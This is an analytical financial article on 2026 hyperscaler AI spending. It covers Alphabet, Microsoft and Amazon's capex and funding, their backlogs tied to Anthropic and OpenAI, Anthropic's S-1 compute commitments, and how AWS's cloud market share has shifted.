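A company with negative free cash flow has to use its savings, borrow, sell shares or sell other assets. Alphabet has done the most to raise money from outside. In June it announced that it had raised $84.8 billion by selling equity, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway. That would pay for about five months of capex at the September quarter's rate.

In the September quarter, Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion by issuing notes and received $12.4 billion from selling shares, which may be part of the total announced in June. Together these brought in more than four times the quarter's cash shortfall, although Alphabet may have used some of the money to repay older debt. It bought back no shares that quarter.

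Selling shares is safer than borrowing if AI revenue is lower than expected, because the company owes no interest and has no repayment date. However, existing shareholders end up owning a smaller part of the company. Alphabet's investors are used to the opposite, since the company was buying back shares a year ago.

Microsoft did not have to raise money for its spending. Its free cash flow covered the $10.2 billion it paid to shareholders in dividends and share purchases, with $8.4 billion left over. That surplus falls to about $1 billion if the new finance leases are treated as borrowing and subtracted from free cash flow.

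Jassy says Amazon can afford its programme. Amazon could raise cash by selling part of its stake in Anthropic, which produced a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion in the March quarter and most of another $53.4 billion gain in the June quarter. These gains are larger than the year's cash shortfall, but they reflect a higher estimate of the stake's value and bring in no cash until Amazon sells some of it. Anthropic's planned stock-market listing could make selling easier. A fall in the value of AI companies would make the stake worth less, perhaps just when lenders were also becoming less willing to finance data centres.

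The companies have also promised payments that are not counted in capex or debt. Alphabet's quarterly filing lists $924.4 billion of purchase commitments and $130.5 billion of data centre and energy leases that have not yet begun, according to Rijo. The purchases include chips, servers and electricity, but also video rights, and the payments are spread over many years.

Rijo also reports that Alphabet has given guarantees worth $98.5 billion for other companies' data centres and power equipment. If a tenant does not pay for a building, Alphabet may have to pay instead. It would probably face most of these claims when demand for AI computing was weak and its own data centres were earning less.

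### How today's spending reaches later profits

Amazon reported its highest operating margin ever, 13.9%, in the same quarter that its cash flow worsened so sharply. This can happen because the cost of a data centre reduces profit only gradually, through depreciation, and a building still under construction is not depreciated at all.

Alphabet's depreciation was $8.4 billion in the September quarter, up 49% from a year earlier. Capex grew 114%, to about six times depreciation. If Alphabet held capex at that level, depreciation would keep rising for years.

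Suppose a company spends $50 billion in cash in a quarter. Three-quarters of it buys chips and servers that the company will use for five years, and the rest pays for buildings that will last 25 years. Once everything is in use, depreciation is about $1.9 billion a quarter on the equipment and $0.1 billion on the buildings, so quarterly profit falls by only about $2 billion.

After a year at this rate, depreciation on the new assets reduces profit by $8 billion a quarter, and after five years by $40 billion. These lives and proportions are assumptions, but $50 billion a quarter is roughly what Alphabet is spending now. Its total operating income was $40.6 billion. Alphabet already records $8.4 billion of depreciation a quarter, so to keep profit at that level it would need about $32 billion a quarter more in earnings before depreciation. Google Cloud added $15.5 billion to its quarterly revenue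 in the past year, so this is achievable only if growth continues for several years and enough of the revenue remains after electricity, staff and other costs.

Microsoft's shift towards processors means its spending can produce revenue sooner, but depreciation will also rise faster than if it had spent the same money on buildings, which last longer. Depreciation could be higher still if chips become outdated before the end of their planned lives. The rising price of older Trainium chips suggests that this isn't happening yet, but a shortage keeps old chips useful, and their owners could retire them early if supply increases.

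### How investors reacted

Microsoft was the only one of the three companies with positive free cash flow in the quarter, and the only one whose shares rose on its results, gaining about 2.5% after hours. Amazon's fell about 7%, and Alphabet's fell nearly 13% over the following day, erasing more than $500 billion of market value, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (2026).

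Three share-price moves are too few to separate the effect of spending from the effect of other surprises in the companies' results. *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026) attributes Amazon's fall to investors punishing overspending. But both Amazon and Alphabet had also disappointed investors in their older businesses. Amazon missed forecasts for earnings and revenue and gave a cautious outlook for the holiday season. Google's search revenue grew 12%, while analysts had expected 15%. Microsoft beat expectations for both revenue and earnings.

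The July results also count against the simplest version of the overspending argument, because Amazon's shares rose even though it had just added $20 billion to its spending plan. Its twelve-month free cash flow was only slightly negative at the time, so investors may object less to the amount of spending than to the need for outside money. Luke Lango, an independent technology analyst whom Gerut quotes, took this view of Alphabet, arguing that it was now using shareholders' money to expand and that its problem was how to pay for the expansion rather than a lack of demand.

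The companies defend their spending by saying they are building for customers who have already signed contracts. Jassy calls AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and argues that AWS must invest to keep its lead. In October 2025 Hood said Microsoft bought processors to match the length of customers' contracts, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. If the customer pays throughout, Microsoft recovers the cost before the chips become outdated, but it has less protection if the customer runs out of money.

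According to Statementdog, Hood also said in July that Microsoft could slow its spending if demand weakened, because so much of the money went on short-lived assets. That is an advantage over spending mostly on buildings, since a company can order fewer chips next year but can't easily stop using half a data centre. How far a company can cut back depends on its contracts with suppliers. Alphabet's $924.4 billion of purchase commitments is more than four times its planned capex for 2026, so it may find it much harder to cut back quickly.

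## The contracts behind the growth: Anthropic, OpenAI and other large buyers

At the end of September 2026, Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet together had about $1.8 trillion of products and services under contract but not yet delivered. *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026) shows that the three backlogs are similar in size but will become revenue at very different speeds.

| Company | Backlog | Change over the year | When it becomes revenue | What it covers |
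|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $578 billion | More than doubled | 6.1 years left on average | Mostly AWS |
| Microsoft | $677 billion | Up 73% | About 30% within 12 months; 2.3 years left on average | All commercial products |
| Alphabet | $560.8 billion | 3.6 times as large | Just over 55% within 24 months | Mostly Google Cloud |

Alphabet's percentage implies at least $308 billion of revenue over two years. That averages $154 billion a year, about 25% more than Google Cloud's current annualized revenue, so Google Cloud could keep growing even if it signed no new contracts. Some of this revenue will come from selling TPU systems.

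Amazon reports an average contract life, 6.1 years, instead of the share of its backlog due within one or two years. Spread evenly over that period, the backlog comes to about $95 billion a year, roughly half of AWS's annualized revenue. Many AWS customers pay as they go and aren't counted in the backlog, so this doesn't make AWS's growth less secure. AWS is also still signing contracts quickly. Its backlog rose by $82 billion in three months, from the $496 billion that *AWS backlog reaches US$496 billion; Amazon to double power capacity by end-2027* (Chen, 2026) reported for June.

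### Why Microsoft's bookings fell while its backlog grew

In the September quarter, Microsoft's commercial bookings, the value of the contracts that customers signed or renewed, fell 12% from a year earlier. The backlog grows whenever bookings exceed deliveries.

A company's backlog can grow even when the value of its new contracts falls. If a company starts the quarter with a backlog of $600 billion, signs $88 billion of contracts, down 12% from $100 billion a year earlier, and delivers $70 billion of services, its backlog rises to $618 billion.

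Microsoft's bookings were being compared with a high year-earlier figure because the company had signed a large Azure contract in the September quarter of 2025. That contract was separate from OpenAI's agreement to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft announced the OpenAI agreement in late October 2025, so it entered the backlog in the December quarter.

The $250 billion agreement accounts for most of the backlog's 73% growth. The backlog rose from about $391 billion in September 2025 to $625 billion in December, and then by only 8% over the next nine months. If it is still $677 billion at the end of 2026, its year-over-year growth will drop from 73% to 8%. Bookings will probably fall much further in the December quarter unless Microsoft signs another $250 billion contract.

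### How much depends on two developers

In January 2026 Hood said OpenAI accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's commercial backlog, or roughly $281 billion. If OpenAI had signed nothing new and used $10 billion in each of the three quarters since December, as it did in the latest one, it would have about $250 billion left.

OpenAI is also a very large AWS customer. It signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract in November 2025, and the two companies expanded it in February 2026 by $100 billion over eight years. The table below combines these figures with the minimum amounts that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has promised to spend.

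| Provider | OpenAI | Anthropic | Both as a share of the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $138 billion | $110.0 billion | Up to 43% |
| Microsoft | About $250 billion | $44.9 billion | About 44% |
| Google Cloud | Not known | $121.3 billion | Up to 22%, for Anthropic alone |

The AWS and Google Cloud shares are upper limits because the developers have already used some of what they signed for. Anthropic also amended its Google contract as late as October, so part of the $121.3 billion may not be in Alphabet's September backlog.

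The three backlogs are therefore weaker evidence of broad demand than their $1.8 trillion total suggests. If OpenAI earned much less than it expects, both Microsoft and AWS would suffer. But even without Anthropic and OpenAI, AWS would still have a backlog of about $330 billion, which is more than its annualized revenue.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic described its contracts in a Form S-1, which companies file with US regulators before selling shares to the public. The 10 November version lists $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic had left the total blank in its first filing, so press reports in October gave totals from $542 billion to about $800 billion.

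Less than a third of the money is for the three hyperscalers. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, gives the terms:

| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

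Anthropic owes these amounts even if it doesn't use the capacity. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can leave a contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. Under its Microsoft contract, Anthropic can also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered. Late deliveries could therefore cost Microsoft some of this revenue and delay the rest.

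In *AI*, a newsletter post about Google's chips, Parekh (2026) puts Anthropic's TPU-related commitments at roughly $400 billion. This is the sum of an earlier Google Cloud minimum of $114.5 billion, an estimated $125–150 billion for more TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, and $161.2 billion of five-year leases for TPU systems through Broadcom, which designs TPUs with Google. With the newer Google Cloud minimum, the total is $408–433 billion.

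This is not a measure of Google's future revenue. Anthropic pays the lease money to Broadcom, and it may spend part of the Google Cloud minimum on things other than TPUs. Google and other suppliers will provide the 2028–2031 capacity. Anthropic has committed to buy that capacity but leaves it out of its table of obligations because the cost depends on how much the suppliers deliver, at what price and under what conditions.

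Anthropic's largest monthly bill may soon come from outside the three hyperscalers. It agreed to pay SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, up to $120.5 billion for Nvidia-based capacity running into 2029. Zinner reports that payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. That is about $37 billion a year, slightly more than the combined annual average of Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. But either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027.

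Anthropic has a good reason to sign longer contracts. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), it spent $5.0 billion in the September quarter on computing under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts. This was one of the two main reasons it went from an operating profit to a loss. While short-term capacity is scarce and expensive, developers may also sign for more than they are sure they will need, which would inflate the backlogs.

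### Whether Anthropic can pay

Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the September quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. At that rate, annual revenue would be $68 billion, just below the $70.7 billion of commitments due over the following twelve months. Anthropic also held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it should have little trouble paying them.

Payments due after the first twelve months will be harder to cover. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its commitments by the end of 2030, an average of about $117 billion a year after those first twelve months. Computing and infrastructure cost 58% of its revenue in the September quarter. To keep to that ratio, it would need annual revenue of about $200 billion, three times its current pace. Its revenue has grown much faster over the past year than this would require, but Anthropic would have to sustain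 the higher revenue for the length of the contracts.

Kahn (2026) writes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic must pay for compute for years, while its own customers can leave at any time. If demand slows, Anthropic's bills stay the same and its margins shrink. Cloud providers would be in a similar position, because they buy chips and buildings before AI developers pay for them.

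Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to this kind of criticism in December 2025. He said the company had to order capacity years before it knew what its revenue would be, and that ordering too little would send customers to competitors. He said it avoided ordering too much by planning around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of possible outcomes. This rule is cautious if the forecasts behind it are good. But he described it before Anthropic signed its current contracts with Google, Amazon and SpaceXAI, so it's not clear that the company still follows it.

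### OpenAI, Meta and Oracle turn to more suppliers

The technology news site The Information reported in late October that OpenAI plans to buy TPUs as well, but gave no financial terms. Parekh adds that OpenAI was advertising for an engineer to lead work on training and running its most advanced models on TPUs. OpenAI had already started renting TPUs through Google Cloud in 2025.

The purchase could be important to Google while adding little to OpenAI's overall supply. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote in August that OpenAI had committed to spending roughly $600 billion on Nvidia servers through 2030. Some of that spending may overlap with OpenAI's cloud contracts, since cloud providers buy Nvidia servers and rent them to developers.

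Meta buys from several providers too. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta had signed a six-year contract with Google Cloud worth more than $10 billion, and Parekh includes it among Google's TPU customers. Amazon lists Meta among the companies that signed new AWS agreements between its July and October results, but gives no amount. Meta is also building its own data centres on a huge scale, so renting from rivals suggests that it can't build fast enough.

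Oracle announced in October that it would offer Google's eighth-generation TPUs on its cloud from 2027, with one type of chip for training and another for inference. It will be the first major cloud outside Google to do so. Oracle is buying the chips for large customers it shares with Google. The companies haven't named these customers, but Parekh suspects that OpenAI is one of them, because it already relies on Oracle for data centres.

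### Suppliers that are also shareholders

Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft own shares in Anthropic. Microsoft also held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's reorganization in October 2025, and Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI.

Some of this financing depends on computing contracts. Amazon bought about $5 billion of Anthropic's shares under an April agreement and offered up to $15 billion more. Zinner reports that Anthropic can draw the additional money in $5 billion installments as it reaches computing-capacity milestones in its Amazon contracts. Google bought about $10 billion of shares and offered up to $20 billion more, subject to revenue targets and conditions in other computing agreements. Anthropic had drawn none of the $20 billion by the end of June.

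Critics call such arrangements circular because a cloud provider can be paying for its own growth. If Amazon invests $5 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic spends it on AWS, AWS reports $5 billion of revenue although no money has come from outside the two companies. If investors then value Anthropic more highly because it is growing, Amazon also reports a gain on its stake in Anthropic.

The cloud providers' investments in their customers can explain only part of these contracts. If Anthropic drew all the money Google offered under the latest agreement and spent it with Google, it would cover about 25% of its minimum spending commitment to Google. The equivalent figure for Amazon is 18%. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, or 11% of Anthropic's minimum with Microsoft. Most of the money therefore has to come from Anthropic's customers or other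 investors. OpenAI's contracts with AWS look more circular, because Amazon's promised investment equals 36% of their value.

Anthropic's accounts also suggest that customers have paid for most of its computing so far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. If it had mainly passed investors' money on to its suppliers, it would have much less left. This is the best evidence against the charge that the spending is circular, but it covers only Anthropic, and only a period when its bills were much smaller than those it now faces.

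Cross-ownership affects the cloud companies' net income more clearly than their cloud revenue. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI reduced its net income by $3.1 billion in the September quarter of 2025 and added $0.2 billion a year later. Microsoft reports that its net income grew 32%, or 18% without this effect. Gains and losses on the shares do not count towards Azure or AWS revenue or the cloud businesses' operating income.

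Owning shares in a customer increases a provider's potential losses. If Anthropic ran short of money, Amazon could lose a major customer and much of the value of its stake while still paying for the capacity it had built. The shares also give the providers limited control, since Anthropic's strategic partners mainly hold non-voting shares. Anthropic's agreements cap Amazon's stake at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, though each investor can waive its own cap.

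Anthropic warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are among its shareholders, also compete with it and could put their own computing needs first, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. The three companies could also learn about Anthropic's plans from the capacity it orders.

### Which provider supplies the AI developers

| Buyer and supplier | Already running | Signed, for later delivery | Planned or announced |
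|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and AWS | Claude on Trainium | Rest of at least $110.0 billion, to 2036 | – |
| Anthropic and Google | Claude on TPUs | Rest of at least $121.3 billion, to 2033; more TPU capacity in 2028–2031, partly from other suppliers | – |
| Anthropic and Microsoft | Spending period began in November 2026 | At least $44.9 billion, to 2033, as Microsoft delivers | – |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | $10 billion of revenue in the September quarter | Rest of the $250 billion | – |
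| OpenAI and AWS | Some capacity, under the 2025 contract | Rest of the $138 billion, including Trainium capacity | – |
| OpenAI and Google | TPU rental, begun in 2025 | – | Purchase of TPUs, terms unknown |
| Meta and AWS | Not known | New agreement, amount unknown | – |
| Oracle and Google | – | – | TPUs on Oracle's cloud from 2027 |

Of the three hyperscalers, Microsoft has the largest known contract with OpenAI, though AWS has also become a major supplier. Anthropic's main supplier is less clear. Anthropic calls Amazon its primary cloud provider and training partner, but its minimum spending with Google is larger and covers a shorter period, so it averages 50% more per year. Amazon could still be the primary provider, because Anthropic can spend more than the minimum with either company.

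The agreements are closer in size when measured by power. An announcement published by GIC, the Singapore sovereign wealth fund and an Anthropic investor, lists up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon and five gigawatts of TPUs from Google and Broadcom. Each is more than the 3.9 gigawatts that AWS added for all its customers in 2025, so neither supplier could deliver it quickly. Amazon's total is also less certain because five gigawatts is a maximum.

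These contracts explain more about future growth than about growth in the September quarter. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs in the quarter were $9.9 billion, equal to about a quarter of the $39 billion year-over-year increase in the three clouds' combined quarterly revenue. Anthropic's share of that increase must have been smaller, because it was already buying computing a year earlier and some of the $9.9 billion went to other suppliers.

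Cloud providers may also receive a smaller part of Anthropic's spending. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, partners will find the sites and power and run the data centres, and Anthropic will lease the computing equipment from them. Anthropic expects a growing share of its computing investment to go to this approach. Google can still gain from the chips if the equipment contains TPUs, but Anthropic would not necessarily rent the capacity from any of the three hyperscalers.

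## Did AWS regain share of the cloud market?

AWS lost share over the year to September 2026. Its growth rate nearly doubled, but the market grew faster than AWS did. Synergy Research Group estimates that companies spent $167.7 billion on cloud infrastructure services in the September quarter, 55% more than a year earlier (ABC Color, *El gasto mundial en servicios en la nube crece un 55 %*, 2026). AWS's share fell from 29% to 26% and Microsoft's from 20% to 19%, while Google's rose from 13% to 16% (Haranas, *Cloud Market Share Q3*, 2026).

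AWS grew 39.3% while the market grew 55%, which implies that its share fell from 29% to about 26% (29 × 1.393 ÷ 1.55). By the same calculation, Microsoft's share fell to about 19%, because Azure's 48% growth was also slower than the market's.

The table shows Synergy's estimates as first published. The March-quarter shares come from CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*, and the market total for that quarter comes from ServerNews.

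| Quarter | Market | Market growth from the previous quarter | AWS growth from the previous quarter | AWS share | Microsoft share | Google share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $107 billion | 8% | 6.9% | 29% | 20% | 13% |
| October–December 2025 | $119 billion | 11% | 7.8% | 28% | 21% | 14% |
| January–March 2026 | $129 billion | 8% | 5.6% | 28% | 21% | 14% |
| April–June 2026 | $143 billion | 11% | 12.4% | 28% | 20% | 15% |
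| July–September 2026 | $168 billion | 17% | 8.9% | 26% | 19% | 16% |

Synergy has since raised its total for the September quarter of 2025 to $108 billion, which is the base for the 55%.

AWS came closest to a recovery in the June quarter of 2026, when it grew slightly faster than the market. Its share probably rose by about 0.3 percentage points, too little to show in figures rounded to whole percentages. In the September quarter, the market grew 17% from the previous quarter, AWS grew about half as fast, and its share fell by two percentage points.

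AWS is also losing share faster than before. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Growth Surge Continues in Q3* (2024) put AWS at 31% in the September quarter of 2024. AWS so lost two percentage points over the following year, when it grew about 20%, and three points the next year, when it grew 39%.

Google gained most of what AWS and Microsoft lost. Oracle rose from 3% to 4%, and Alibaba stayed at 4%. The combined share of the three largest providers rose from 61% in late 2023 to 63% in late 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). It has since fallen back to 61%, a decline ServerNews links to the rapid growth of the neoclouds.

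### Estimates from other firms

Other research firms define the market differently and get a higher share for AWS. Omdia's *Global Cloud Infrastructure Spending Rose 29% in Q4 2025* put AWS at 32%, Microsoft at 22% and Google at 12% of a $110.9 billion market. Omdia's figures for the previous quarter were the same for AWS and Microsoft and 11% for Google, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cloud market grows 25 per cent as enterprises move beyond AI pilots* (2025).

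Those estimates predate most of the market's acceleration, but they allow a rough test of whether AWS kept its share. The test assumes that Google's infrastructure revenue grew 76% in the year to September 2026, the low end of the range for Google Cloud without chip sales. For AWS to have kept its 32% of Omdia's market, the providers outside the top three would then have had to grow only about 22% combined. Haranas reports that Oracle's cloud revenue grew 62% and Alibaba's 45%, and several neoclouds are growing very fast. AWS therefore almost certainly lost share on Omdia's definition too.

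Gartner (2025) measures only infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the rental of basic computing, storage and networking. AWS's share of that market fell from 39.0% in 2023 to 37.7% in 2024, while Microsoft's and Google's rose. Gartner's figure for 2024 is nearly seven points above Synergy's for the September quarter of that year, so comparing one research firm's estimate with an earlier estimate from another could easily show a gain for AWS that never happened.

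### Counting dollars instead of percentages

In October 2025 Jassy defended AWS's slower growth by arguing that percentages flatter smaller rivals. Counting the added dollars removes this advantage.

| Business | Quarterly revenue added, year to September 2025 | Quarterly revenue added, year to September 2026 | Part of the three's combined revenue, September 2025 | Part of the three's combined revenue, September 2026 |
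|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $5.5 billion | $13.0 billion | 46.7% | 41.9% |
| Azure | $6.4 billion | $10.8 billion | 31.7% | 30.2% |
| Google Cloud | $3.8 billion | $15.5 billion | 21.5% | 27.9% |

Jassy's argument was already wrong about Azure when he made it, because Azure had added more dollars of revenue than AWS over the previous year. Outsiders couldn't check this until Microsoft published Azure's figures in September 2026.

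The argument is stronger a year later, because AWS has overtaken Azure in added revenue and may have overtaken Google Cloud too. Google Cloud added $2.5 billion more than AWS, but its total includes sales of TPU systems, which probably brought in between $1 billion and $4 billion. If those sales exceeded $2.5 billion, AWS added the most revenue of the three, excluding chip sales.

That would still not mean AWS had gained share. A provider's share falls when it earns a smaller part of new revenue than of existing revenue. AWS had nearly 47% of the three companies' combined revenue in September 2025 but earned only 33% of what they added over the next year. Without $3 billion of TPU systems, AWS would have 43% of the combined revenue, still almost four points lower than a year earlier. In the wider market, AWS started the year with 29% of total spending and received roughly a fifth of the new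 spending.

Jassy has a fair point about difficulty, since adding $13 billion of quarterly revenue takes about the same number of chips and megawatts whether a company starts from $15 billion or $33 billion. By that standard, AWS had an excellent year. Revenue growth in dollars is the right measure for investors who want to know whether AWS is building and selling as much as its rivals.

### The gap in growth rates

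Azure was growing about 20 percentage points faster than AWS in September 2025, but only about 9 points faster a year later. AWS's growth fell further behind that of Google Cloud and the market as a whole, however.

| Quarter | AWS growth from a year earlier | Azure's lead | Google Cloud's lead | The market's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 20.2% | 20 points | 14 points | 8 points |
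| January–March 2026 | 28% | 12 points | 35 points | 7 points |
| April–June 2026 | 36.7% | 5 points | 45 points | 6 points |
| July–September 2026 | 39.3% | 9 points | 64 points | 16 points |

The gap between Azure's growth rate and AWS's had been narrowing, but it widened from 5 percentage points to 9 in the latest quarter. It was still less than half as wide as a year earlier. AWS's market share is now seven points above Microsoft's, down from nine a year ago. A narrower growth gap only slows Azure's gains on AWS. AWS would have to grow faster than Azure to increase its lead again in relative terms.

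Through June, the market grew a fairly steady six to eight percentage points faster than AWS. AWS's growth accelerated roughly in line with everyone else's, and its share barely moved. The gap then more than doubled in the third quarter, mostly because market growth jumped from 43% to 55%, while AWS's growth rose by less than three points.

### What Synergy counts

Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026) defines the market as IaaS, platform as a service (PaaS) and hosted private cloud. PaaS covers tools for building and running software, such as managed databases, and hosted private cloud means machines that a provider runs for a single customer. The definition excludes finished applications, known as software as a service (SaaS). The top three providers together held 63% of this market in the June quarter, or 67% if hosted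 private cloud is left out. CRN's article mistakenly gives 67% as their share of the whole market.

The boundary between cloud infrastructure and SaaS is partly a matter of judgement. In 2024 Synergy reclassified some of Azure's revenue as SaaS, which lowered Microsoft's share of the infrastructure market without any change in customer spending. Market-share figures for Microsoft published before the reclassification are not comparable with later ones.

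For Google, the definition should exclude Workspace and TPU systems, which are equipment rather than a service. Synergy's July release doesn't mention the systems, but its estimates provide indirect evidence of whether it counts them. After allowing for rounding, a 13% share in the September 2025 quarter corresponds to revenue of $13.5–14.6 billion, which is $0.6–1.7 billion less than Google Cloud reported. The gap for the September 2026 quarter is $3.0–4.7 billion.

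The revenue that Synergy leaves out therefore grew by at least 75% in a year, which would be unusually fast for office subscriptions alone. The growth would be well explained if Synergy also excludes TPU systems. The acquisition of Wiz could explain part of it if Synergy treats Wiz's products as SaaS.

The 2025 shortfall is oddly small, though. If it was all Workspace, then Workspace earned at most $1.7 billion a quarter, while Microsoft's comparable business earns about $25 billion. Omdia's estimate of an 11% share for Google in the same quarter implies that it counted only about $11 billion of Google's revenue, compared with Synergy's $14 billion. Synergy may overstate Google's share, but both firms' estimates moved in the same direction.

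Even if Synergy had wrongly included $4 billion of TPU systems in the market total, removing them would raise AWS's share by only about 0.6 points, too little to recover the share it had lost.

### Anthropic and SpaceX as cloud providers

SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in 2026, and Anthropic entered Synergy's top ten for the first time in the September quarter. Synergy put SpaceX's share of the market at 3%, Anthropic's at 2% and OpenAI's at around 1%.

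A market total that counts AI developers as providers can include the same computing twice. Suppose a software company pays Anthropic $100 to use Claude through its API, and Anthropic pays AWS $40 for the computing. If Synergy counts both payments in full, the market total rises by $140, although the software company spent only $100. The same thing happens when Microsoft rents machines from a neocloud and resells the capacity to Azure's customers. Synergy's releases don't mention deducting resold capacity.

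Anthropic's 2% share is about $3.4 billion, a fifth of the $17.0 billion of revenue it reported for the quarter. Synergy must be leaving out most of Anthropic's sales, probably including subscriptions to the Claude apps, which resemble SaaS. This limits the possible double counting. SpaceX, whose 3% share is about $5 billion, supplies Anthropic. Renting out its own machines is ordinary cloud business, but some of that capacity may be counted again when Anthropic sells access to a model running on it.

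The correction most favourable to AWS would remove all three newcomers from the 2026 market and leave the 2025 market unchanged, giving AWS a share of 27.7%. Removing $4 billion of TPU systems as well would raise it to about 28.4%, still below the 29% of a year earlier. This overcorrects, since SpaceX's data centres compete with AWS for customers and belong in the market. Double counting could instead be removed by subtracting what Anthropic and OpenAI pay their cloud providers from those providers' revenue, including AWS's.

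### AWS's smaller share of AI services

AWS appears to have a much smaller share of AI services than of the cloud as a whole. AI services bring in about a third of the market's revenue, according to Monitor's *Prihodki oblačnih storitev dosegli rekordnih 168 milijard dolarjev* (2026), a Slovenian report on Synergy's data. That is about $56 billion for the September quarter. Amazon has said only that AWS's AI business exceeds an annualized $25 billion, or about $6.3 billion a quarter, which would be 11% of the $56 billion.

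The true share is probably higher than 11%, because Amazon first gave the $25 billion figure in July and the business was at least doubling each year. But AWS would have needed about $14.5 billion of AI revenue in the quarter to match its 26% share of the whole market. Amazon and Synergy may also classify AI revenue differently, so the estimate is rough.

This difference could explain much of the lost share. Synergy reported in July that services specific to generative AI were growing 165% a year. If they kept that pace and now make up a third of the market, the rest of the market grew by about 28%. AWS's non-AI revenue grew by 17–30% in the year to June, so AWS may have roughly held its share of ordinary cloud services. It lost share overall because it is relatively small in the fastest-growing part of the market.

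It is harder to tell whether AWS gained or lost share in AI. It gained share if its AI revenue grew by more than the market's 165%, but Amazon has said only that its growth was in triple digits.

### The growth AWS would need

AWS must match the market's growth rate to hold its share and exceed it to gain share. The table starts from AWS's current 26% share and covers one year. The second column shows the quarterly growth the market would need from now on to reach the given growth rate in calendar 2027.

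| Market growth in 2027 | Market growth per quarter | AWS growth to hold 26% | AWS growth to reach 27% | AWS growth to return to 29% | AWS share if it grows 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | About 5% | 30% | 35% | 45% | 28.0% |
| 40% | About 7.5% | 40% | 45% | 56% | 26.0% |
| 55% | About 11% | 55% | 61% | 73% | 23.5% |

Amazon forecasts that AWS will grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, but this would raise its market share only if the market slowed considerably. The market's weakest quarterly growth in the past year was about 8%, in the March quarter. If it kept growing at that rate, it would still expand by about 43% in 2027. If the market grew by 55% in both years and AWS met its forecast with 40%, AWS's share would fall to about 21%.

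Growth is likely to slow somewhat. Gartner (2026) expects spending on IaaS designed for AI to grow 96% in 2026 and 56.5% in 2027. This category totals only $42 billion in 2026, so the forecast is a better guide to the direction of the AI market than to its size. But recent forecasts of slower growth have been too low. Omdia expected the cloud market to grow 27% in 2026, while Synergy estimates that it grew 35%, 43% and 55% in the first three quarters.

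AWS could also gain if some of its new competitors fail. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told Haranas that many of the newcomers will struggle to make a profit and that he expects consolidation. Customers of the failed companies would need capacity elsewhere, and AWS could win them only if it had machines to rent. AWS would gain less if one of the AI developers failed, because Anthropic and OpenAI are also two of its largest customers.
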